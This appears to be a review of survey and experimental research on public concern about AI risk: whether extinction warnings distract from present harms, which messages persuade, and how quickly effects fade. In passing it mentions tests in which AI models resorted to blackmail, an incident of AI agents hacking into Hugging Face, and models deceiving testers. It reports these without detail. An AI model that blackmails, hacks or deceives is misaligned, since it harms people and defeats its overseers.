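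*The politics of intersecting crises* (Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues, 2022) compared Canadians in areas with many COVID-19 cases to those in areas with few. Local cases had no significant effect on how important people thought climate change was, though the study could have missed effects smaller than about 0.2 SD. In a separate experiment, Americans and Canadians chose between imaginary packages of pandemic relief. Adding popular climate measures raised support by 12 to 14 points out of 100, so respondents were apparently willing for their governments to deal with both crises at once.

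Other results suggest that one worry can crowd out another. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (2022) followed nearly 8,000 Norwegians from January 2020 to January 2021 and found a small but statistically significant fall in worry about climate change, mainly among people born before 1980. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes a survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less when a message mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than when it was about climate change alone.

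In the autumn of 2023, Błaszczyk and Dyczek had interviewers ask 2,014 Ukrainians how much the war had changed their lives and how worried they were about suffering extreme weather in the next three years. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. This was a single survey, so it can't show that the war caused the difference. Some people give high answers to any question about how bad things are, and people in a damaged house have good reason to fear a storm. But if people had a fixed amount of worry and the war used it up, those it affected most should have been less worried about the weather.

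The best evidence for crowding out comes from recessions. Meyer (2022), in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, estimates that among Americans in the labour force, each extra percentage point of local unemployment lowered the probability of believing that climate change was real and required action by three to five points. But Meyer measured a belief, and people who fear for their jobs would have a motive to doubt a problem whose solution might cost them money even if their capacity for worry were unlimited. *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* reports that when unemployment rose in a Californian county, fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue, which is a measure of priority rather than worry.

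Politics may also have contributed to the decline in climate belief during that recession. Anthony Leiserowitz and Matto Mildenberger surveyed the same Americans in late 2008, when the recession was already under way, and again in 2011. They concluded that changes in climate beliefs followed political cues more than economic hardship. In E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, Leiserowitz expected climate attitudes to hold steady in the next downturn even as voters focused on the economy.

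### Why attention can run out when worry does not

Attention takes time, so someone who spends a fixed twenty minutes a day on the news cannot read more about the pandemic without reading less about something else. Worry, as pollsters measure it, takes almost no time because it is mostly a standing opinion that people report when asked. A person can be afraid of snakes for years and rarely think about them. Surveys don't measure how many worries a person can dwell on at once, which is probably only one or two.

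The difference also depends partly on how pollsters ask the questions. If they asked people to divide 100 points among their worries, instead of asking about each worry separately, worry would look finite too.

One worry may increase others, because frightened people tend to see more danger everywhere. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people a newspaper-style account of a death. Readers then gave higher estimates of how often people died of many other causes, including ones unrelated to the story.

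The COVID-19 pandemic barely changed how serious Britons thought climate change was, so an open letter about extinction from AI seems unlikely to make people worry less about deepfakes. But extinction and deepfakes are both dangers of AI, which could change the result in either direction. Readers might focus on one danger of AI at a time, and so worry less about deepfakes. Or they might conclude that a technology with one serious danger probably has others, and worry more.

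### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first version of the distraction hypothesis directly. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

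Each participant in the main treatment groups saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the prose would be similar across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they said how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might base their answers partly on how bad the outcome would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions.

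| Effect of the existential headlines, compared with no headlines | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (may be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (may be chance) | +0.07 (may be chance) |
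| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (may be chance) |

The labels account for the number of hypotheses because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 across the three experiments. If none were true, about three or four would still pass the usual significance test by chance.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, assuming a standard deviation of about one point, which is common on a five-point scale. Participants who saw these headlines also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, though this increase was only about half to two-thirds as large. This is the opposite of existential risk distracting people from immediate harm, but only the first experiment shows it clearly.

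Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the critics. People who had read about extinction thought that harms such as bias would matter less if they happened, perhaps because those harms look minor next to human extinction. The third experiment was larger and did not find this fall. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so on its own it makes a fall of more than 0.2 points unlikely. But there is no good reason to ignore the second experiment. A simple average of the two gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, and the same average for likelihood gives a rise of about 0.2. Extinction headlines may therefore lead people to think of present harms as slightly more likely and slightly less serious, though both averages are small enough to be due to chance.

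Participants also started out rating immediate harms well above existential harm, both on how capable AI was of causing them and on how likely it was to do so. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate risks, but none of these questions measured worry. On the question about impact, the closest to severity, participants rated the two kinds of risk about the same. The scale's upper limit may explain this, because someone who rates the impact of biased software at 8 can rate that of an existential catastrophe only two points higher.

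Participants could also rate both risks higher at once, so the ratings don't show what people would give up. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of existential risk by 0.10 points more than ratings of immediate harms, which narrowed the lead of immediate harms. The difference was 0.13 in the third experiment. Even if people became more concerned about both, someone dividing a fixed budget according to these ratings would move a little money away from present harms. The first two experiments also had participants rank the risks, which forces a choice, and asked whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article focuses on the ratings.

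Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered questions immediately afterwards. They had already lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more, while critics were complaining about the warnings as a whole. A more demanding test would be to send people stories about rogue agents for a month and then let them choose between reading about loss of control and biased hiring software.

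In the University of Zurich article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview from September 2026, still relies on these experiments for its evidence about individuals. It says they count against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around well-documented harms.

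### News space, laws and money

Unlike worry, news coverage is limited by space and staff. A newspaper that sends both of its technology reporters to a summit on extinction can't also have them investigate hiring software. But editors can make room for AI by cutting other subjects, as they do when a war starts. In the pandemic study by Sisco and colleagues, more coverage of COVID-19 coincided with less coverage of climate change and terrorism, but with more coverage of unemployment and the economy, which the virus had made newsworthy. A story about a rogue AI agent could similarly lead an editor to commission one about chatbots and children.

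Only about one in 36 articles on AI mentioned existential risk between 2022 and 2024, so removing all of them would have made little room for other topics. The proportion may have been much higher in September 2026. A researcher could test for crowding out by checking whether articles about present harms became rarer in the weeks when warnings about extinction peaked.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the political version of the argument step by step and find little support for it. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They think ChatGPT explains the surge of investment better than talk of extinction does, and that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy dominated policy debates without such talk. They also point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But they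 accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so people who worry about different risks will want different rules.

Their evidence on attention and funding comes largely from a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk. He looked for signs that present harms had lost out after extinction became a prominent subject that spring:

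- President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. The British summit gave more support to the critics, since three of its four discussions of risks concerned subjects related to existential risk.
- Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. Grunewald also estimated how searches for each of 14 topics changed with interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3 SD for each SD of interest in existential risk, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.
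- Prominent researchers on present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

The review shows that public attention to present harms did not disappear, but it doesn't show how much attention they would have received without the extinction warnings. ChatGPT had made every aspect of AI more prominent, so searches and grants could have risen even if the warnings slowed their growth. Foundations also plan months ahead, so an effect on funding might not have appeared by August 2023. Grunewald calls each kind of evidence weak on its own, and his statistical model assumes that nothing else affected both interest in extinction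 and interest in the other topics.

The evidence from later events is mixed. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots addressed a present harm, and legislators passed it after more than two years of warnings about extinction. In Britain, however, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is close to what the critics had predicted, that a public body would study the gravest dangers and leave discrimination to others. But it is a weak example of distraction, because ministers presented the change as a turn towards crime and national security. President Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended its provisions on both bias and dangerous capabilities.

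### The reverse effect

Concern about chatbots' present harms could also crowd out concern about extinction. Some people who worry about extinction complain that arguments about biased or offensive chatbots have made "AI safety" sound partisan, and that some politicians therefore stop listening before anyone mentions loss of control. Others fear that legislators will fix the visible problems and think they have done enough.

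Hoes and Gilardi's design could show whether talk of present harms affects concern about catastrophe, since one group saw only headlines about immediate harms. Their article charts that group's ratings of existential risk in the third experiment, but the text doesn't estimate how far they differed from the control group's. The researchers have published their data, so others can calculate the difference. The result may differ from the one for extinction headlines. A reader who learns that AI could escape human control can easily infer that it could also spread lies, but news of a biased hiring program gives little reason to expect a takeover.

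Remedies for different AI risks may reinforce each other more than worries about those risks do. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction. An outside auditor with access to a company's systems can look for both discrimination and signs that a model deceives its testers, and a law requiring companies to report incidents can cover both. But an auditor's time is limited, and someone has to decide how to divide it between the two.

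## Which messages change concern, and by how much

Campaigners who want stricter rules for AI disagree about how to win public support. Some want to start with jobs and children, which people already worry about, and others want to say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Researchers have tested both kinds of message, and most tests recorded which messages people preferred or what they said right after reading one. Very few followed people for weeks or measured what they did.

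### Jobs and children, or extinction

The case for starting with everyday harms comes mainly from Trippenbach and colleagues. In the five-country survey they draw on, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. A campaign on these subjects can use existing worry. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it would also lead to laws against greater dangers, much as separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting environmental agenda.

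Nate Soares, among the best-known advocates of plain speech about AI risk, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2025 essay, he argued that people usually listen seriously when a speaker treats extinction as a sensible and widely shared concern, but that mentioning it sheepishly makes it sound like an embarrassing thing to believe. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, adds that sceptical friends and relatives had mostly never understood what the risks were, rather than rejecting the arguments for catastrophic risk, and that a short explanation often helped.

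Plain speech also makes it harder for politicians to satisfy the public with minor measures such as age limits for chatbots.

### Ranking eighteen messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to find the messages that would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

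Each person therefore saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, or each of the 18 about 3.3 times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score such a test is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If people choose a message as the best 1,200 times and as the worst 600 times out of 3,500, it scores (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,500, or 0.17. If everyone chose at random, each message would score about zero, because people would pick it as the best a quarter of the time and as the worst equally often.

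Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also did well, and their scores were closer together than those for any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about existential risk scored lowest. In the detailed results, existential risk came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it did worst in every demographic group. The mental health average was low mainly because people disliked one message, in which someone recalls AI as a good therapist that later made them doubt what was real.

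This ranking doesn't show that any message changes anyone's mind. Every answer adds a point to one message and takes a point from another, so the scores always balance out around zero. Some messages would come top and others last whether all 18 were useless or all were excellent. Someone who already fears for their job may choose the jobs message every time without becoming more worried or more likely to sign a petition.

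People are also poor judges of which messages persuade. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared ratings of expected persuasiveness with measurements of actual persuasion for 151 pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in only 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The ranking also depends on which themes a study includes. In *Study Report*, Travis M. had 403 Americans rate their concern about 16 AI issues in the same month. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked above job losses, and none of those three was among Trippenbach and colleagues' six themes.

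Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give another reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A jobs message could therefore be the most compelling of the 18 and still bring in few signatures. The researchers say openly that they want to mobilise the public and think extinction is the wrong way to do it. That doesn't invalidate their data, but they also wrote the messages, and with only three per theme, a better-written extinction message might have done better.

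### Reading a long warning

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recorded the opinions of Americans without a computing background before and after they read one of five randomly assigned packets about AI, each seven or eight pages long. Four packets neutrally explained either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Two of these used human-like wording (the model "thinks") and two avoided it. The fifth, "Doomsday", contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

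Hou and colleagues compared the 97 Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The 337 people who read about language models are a better comparison, because they answered the same questions after reading something neutral.

| Five-point scale | Doomsday readers, before → after | Change | Change after the neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 → 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.13 | −0.53 |
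| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 → 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 → 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.35 | +0.21 |

If the standard deviation is about one point, the Doomsday packet made people's view of AI's effect on society about 0.5 SD more negative than a neutral packet did, and reduced their faith in safety testing by about the same amount. These are large effects for a single reading session.

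Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell in every group, even among Doomsday readers, but the second questionnaire contained more extreme statements, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn AI off. Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday result inconclusive. However, Doomsday readers ended up about 0.2 points more worried about losing control than readers of the neutral packets, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance would rarely produce this difference.

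Human-like wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A text's claims about AI evidently matter more, at least immediately, than whether it says a model "thinks" or "processes".

Participants earned $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, and Hou and colleagues included only participants who passed a comprehension test. Few people who come across a warning about AI will read it as thoroughly as they did.

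At a Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of extinction, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

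The rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven brackets, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are ranked from lowest to highest. It can jump by 20 points when a few people in the middle move up one bracket. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer as before, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

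These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times that of AI researchers in a 2023 survey. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results. There was no control group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and knew what the organisers wanted to find. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. The event shows that a plain statement of extinction risk doesn't necessarily drive an interested audience away, but it is weak evidence about how other people would respond.

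Wilson compared four arguments for catastrophic risk in a pilot study. Each of 100 Americans read one short text and then said whether it had changed their concern. Overall, 79% said they were more concerned. The question offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned" option, which suggested the expected answer. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

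| Text | Average change in concern (−1 to 3) | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| A story in which people gradually lose control of AI | 1.88 | 4 min 11 s |
| Experts are worried | 1.52 | 1 min 37 s |
| An analogy with an eight-year-old who has to hire adults | 1.36 | 3 min 11 s |
| AI takes its goals literally and seeks power to achieve them | 1.24 | 3 min 5 s |

The story did best, but differences this large could easily arise by chance. With 25 people per text, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more between two texts. It is still useful as a source of arguments to test in a larger experiment, with a control group that reads about something unrelated.

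### Emphasis framing

Emphasis framing means stressing some aspects of a subject over others, so that people give those aspects more weight when they form an opinion. In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans read a roughly 400-word mock news article on the benefits of AI, one on its risks, or, in the control group, only a definition of AI. The risk article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. On seven-point scales, its readers scored 0.67 points lower than the control group on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and 0.21 points higher on support for federal regulation. The published p-values imply effects of about 0.4 and 0.1 standard deviations.

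Those figures may be too high. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so this rule removed no one from it. The control group had 1,330 people and the other groups had fewer than 900 each, so if the groups started out equal, about a third of the people given an article are missing from the results. Those who remained were probably more interested in AI. In an earlier experiment, a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity" barely changed support for developing AI, which was 55% with the warning and 58% without it.

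Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, also found that a message changed beliefs more than policy support. They gave 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental harms, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about harms lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, or very roughly 0.6 SD. It also lowered their expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 11 points (0.2 SD), although it didn't discuss humanity in general. Support for regulating AI companies rose by only 5 points (0.1 SD).

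In both experiments, the message changed beliefs about its own subject several times as much as it changed support for regulation. One reason may be that most people already favoured regulation, so there was less room for support to grow. A campaign that reports only how much concern it raised will therefore make its effect on policy look larger than it is.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested statements about automation and AI by an invented politician on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points from a baseline of 64%, or by about 0.2 SD if opinions follow a bell curve. An optimistic statement lowered that share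 by 2.6 points. A balanced statement that combined the two raised it by 4.0 points, close to the sum of the separate effects (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1). A warning may therefore lose over a third of its effect in ordinary politics, where people hear both sides.

Telling people that the danger is near doesn't seem to raise concern much. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Menon and Zhang told people that AI able to take their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earlier dates were not significantly more alarmed than those who read 2060. But Choi found in 2023 that people saw more risk when AI's effects seemed near, so the question isn't settled.

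### Combining the two approaches

A campaign can address both chatbots and extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show, moment by moment, how they felt about what they heard. The firm tried to build trust by first discussing present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, and then use that trust to introduce catastrophic risk.

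In July, the second step failed with half the audience. The script supported it with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

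This is the most direct attempt so far to settle the dispute between the two strategies, and it suggests that a real incident can connect them. But different people took part in each round, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Engagious gives no scores or group sizes. A randomised experiment could isolate the incident's effect by giving everyone the same opening and conclusion, with the executives' warnings in the middle for half the participants and the incident for the rest.

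The focus groups also suggest that people can agree with a message's conclusion without accepting its most frightening part. In July, participants supported the six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign for these measures gains little from arguing about extinction, though a campaign for a halt to advanced AI probably has to make that argument.

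### Who gives the warning

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger. Some people read a text from a scientist and others read the same information from a news outlet, but this made almost no difference to any outcome. The news version reported scientists' findings, so both groups had a scientist to trust, which makes the small difference less surprising. The experiment leaves open whether a scientist is more convincing than a film star or a senator.

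Insiders who warn about their own industry should in theory be especially persuasive. In 1966 Elaine Walster and colleagues found that a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. Audiences seem to believe people who speak against their own interest. The heads of AI companies lose this advantage with anyone who suspects a commercial motive behind their warnings. The conservatives in the Engagious groups may have suspected such a motive, or may have just disliked the executives.

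Wilson's text about worried experts took less than half as long to read as the story about losing control and raised concern almost as much, though the study was too small to show that the two were equally effective. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, however, messages about jobs and children did better when they described a risk than when they mentioned how many other people agreed.

Some people in AI safety suspect that the mostly male researchers who warn about AI risk fail to reach people unlike themselves. But in surveys, women have been more supportive than men of regulating AI and pausing its development, which is evidence against a strong version of this idea. Women might be even more supportive if more of the warnings came from women. An experiment could test this by showing people the same text with different names and photographs.

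### Which audiences respond

Marketers often divide the public into segments and write a message for each. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* sorts 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group was "Concerned Pragmatists" at 43%, followed by "Extreme Alarm" at 29%, "Moderate Skeptics" at 18% and "AI Ambivalent" at 11%. People who were more alarmed about AI also thought speeding and drunk driving were worse problems where they lived, so some of the alarm may reflect a general tendency to see danger.

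Trippenbach and colleagues found 20 segments of the public across five countries and recommend focusing on two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs, while "World Guardians" are older and more affluent and worry about future generations. The researchers chose these groups partly because they vote, protest and sign petitions more than most people. This is a sensible way to find likely activists, but the study did not test whether a warning affects these groups more than others.

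Demographic differences in concern can be small. In Travis M.'s study, age, sex, education, politics, income, religion and several other traits together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern. People's general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation across the study's 16 issues, so someone who worried a lot about deepfakes usually worried about job losses too. Political views made little difference in October 2025, but polls since then have found more concern among Democrats than Republicans.

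People's prior knowledge and beliefs may matter more than their age or sex. At Harvard, nine of the 15 people who knew a little about AI risk raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers had more to learn from an hour of argument, although they may also have been more eager to agree with the speaker. In Battiston and colleagues' study, political messages brought optimists and pessimists about the technology closer together, because the pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out optimistic and the optimistic statement had more effect on those who started out pessimistic.

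Showing that a message works better on one audience than another takes a very large experiment. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves, such as men and women, the margin of error for the difference between the message's effects on the two halves is twice as large as for its overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself.

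### Outside the survey and after it

An experiment that questions people a minute after they read a warning shows the message at its strongest. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares that setting with everyday life, using arguments about universal basic income instead of AI risk. In a survey, a single open conversation with a chatbot that argued against people's existing view moved them by 0.36 SD. Other people used a chatbot for eight weeks while it slipped similar arguments into ordinary conversations. This had little effect, 0.31 SD less than the single conversation. The paper also reports a remaining effect of 0.10 SD three weeks later.

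People taking a survey concentrate on one subject and know they will soon be asked for their opinion, whereas in everyday life a sentence about basic income competes for attention with the recipe or email they wanted help with. Seeing a warning about AI in a news feed is probably closer to the eight weeks of everyday use than to the survey.

The longest follow-up also comes from outside AI risk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with people 5 to 10 months after a persuasive conversation. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

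The effects of real campaigns also fade quickly. In 2006, the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign to run television advertisements in randomly chosen places and weeks. The advertisements clearly raised support for Perry, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

Suppose a long warning about AI raises concern by 0.4 SD and keeps 14% of its effect, as the conversations with an AI did. In a country where 73% of people are concerned, the share among readers would rise to 84% that day and fall to about 75% within a year. Nobody knows whether warnings about AI fade at this rate. The effect could last longer if new incidents remind people of what they read, or if readers join an organisation and keep hearing about the subject.

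### From concern to action

Battiston and colleagues gave participants a chance to act on their opinions by signing one of three Change.org petitions, one optimistic about AI, one pessimistic and one balanced. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Signing meant following a link to another website at the end of a long survey, so some of the others who said they would sign may have intended to but given up. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

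The optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share of people willing to sign a petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that political statements about AI shift the policies people want but make them less likely to mobilise. This counts against the hope that a balanced message will bring campaigners more supporters, though a politician's promise to deal with the problem may also make a petition seem unnecessary. The experiment was less suited to detecting changes in actual signatures. With about 2,700 people for each statement and a signing rate of 3%, it could reliably detect only changes of at least about 1.2 points, equivalent to a 40% rise or fall in signatures.

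Research on donations shows a similar pattern. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people gave more real money to charity after talking with an AI than after talking with professional canvassers. When researchers offered the same people a new chance to give about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

Films can hold people's attention for much longer than headlines can. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change, as a success in mobilising the public. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that it increased viewers' knowledge, concern and willingness to reduce their emissions, but her follow-up suggested that this willingness didn't necessarily lead to action. A film about AI could similarly raise concern without changing what viewers do.

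### The studies side by side

Effects in SD are approximate where researchers published only points or percentages.

| Study | Design | Outcome | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people ranked 18 messages | Which message is most compelling | Jobs highest, existential risk lowest; no measure of change | During the survey |
| Hou and colleagues | Random assignment; 97 read "Doomsday", 337 a neutral packet on language models | View of AI's effect on society | About 0.5 SD more negative | Same session |
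| Kestin and Soares | 89 people before and after a talk; no control group | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Median +20 points, average +6 | Same evening |
| Wilson | 100 people read one of four texts; no control group | Self-reported change in concern | 79% more concerned | Same session |
| Mock news articles, May 2024 | Random assignment, about 3,000 people | Risks against benefits; support for regulation | 0.4 SD; 0.1 SD | Same session |
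| Brodeur and colleagues | Random assignment, 2,142 people | AI's effect on the environment; support for regulation | 0.6 SD; 0.1 SD | Same session |
| Battiston and colleagues | Random assignment, 11,418 people | Demand for political action; petitions | +6.7 points after the pessimistic statement; 43% said they would sign, 3% did | Same session |
| UC Merced | Random assignment to early or late dates | Alarm about AI and jobs | No significant difference | Same session |
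| Engagious | Two rounds of focus groups | Reactions to scripts | A real incident worked better than executives' warnings; no figures | During the session |
| Ward's team | Random assignment, 1,794 people | Concern after a story about one victim instead of statistics | About 0.1 SD | Same session |
| Oxford study | Random assignment, 1,200 people | Share calling existential risk "extremely high" | 9% after the fear article, 2% in the control group | Same session |
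| Hoes and Gilardi | Random assignment, 10,800 people | AI's capability to cause existential harm | About 0.25 SD | Same session |
| As-If Machine (not about AI risk) | Random assignment, 1,007 and 894 people | Policy attitudes after writing a personal story instead of reading one | 0.16 SD and 0.54 SD | Same session |
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (not about AI risk) | One open conversation, or eight weeks of hidden arguments | Views on basic income | 0.36 SD; little effect | At the end, and three weeks later (0.10 SD) |
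| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (not about AI risk) | Conversations with an AI or a human persuader | Attitudes | 12.9 and 7.3 points at first; 1.9 and 0.4 later | At once, and after 5 to 10 months |

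## Concern in proportion to the risk

A message that raises concern can leave people better or worse informed, depending on how worried they already were and how large the danger is. A news story about cloned voices helps a grandfather who would have wired money to anyone who sounded like his grandson, but not a neighbour who has already stopped answering the phone. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they measure only the change in concern.

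### How a scare grows

In an availability cascade, a claim becomes more believable because more people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, trace this to two motives. People who know little about a subject treat others' apparent beliefs as evidence, and people who doubt the claim keep quiet or pretend to agree for fear of disapproval. The claim then comes up more often in conversation and the news, so examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems more likely.

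Two people can be enough to start a cascade. Suppose each person has evidence about whether a chemical is dangerous that is right two times out of three, and people state their opinions in turn. If the first two agree, the third should side with them even if his own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The same reasoning applies to everyone after him, so a thousand people can agree on the strength of two people's evidence. The first two are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so when they agree, they are wrong one time in five.

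Kuran and Sunstein's examples include Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used unfinished tests on rodents to estimate that Alar would cause cancer in about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the story in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then many schools had stopped serving apples. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The agency later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000. Among 20 million exposed children, that would mean 80 cancers, compared with about 4,800 under the council's estimate.

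Kuran and Sunstein argue that officials didn't dare tell worried parents to wait for more research. This is plausible, but they had no measure of what the officials privately believed. Some scientists also maintained years later that the case against Alar was sound.

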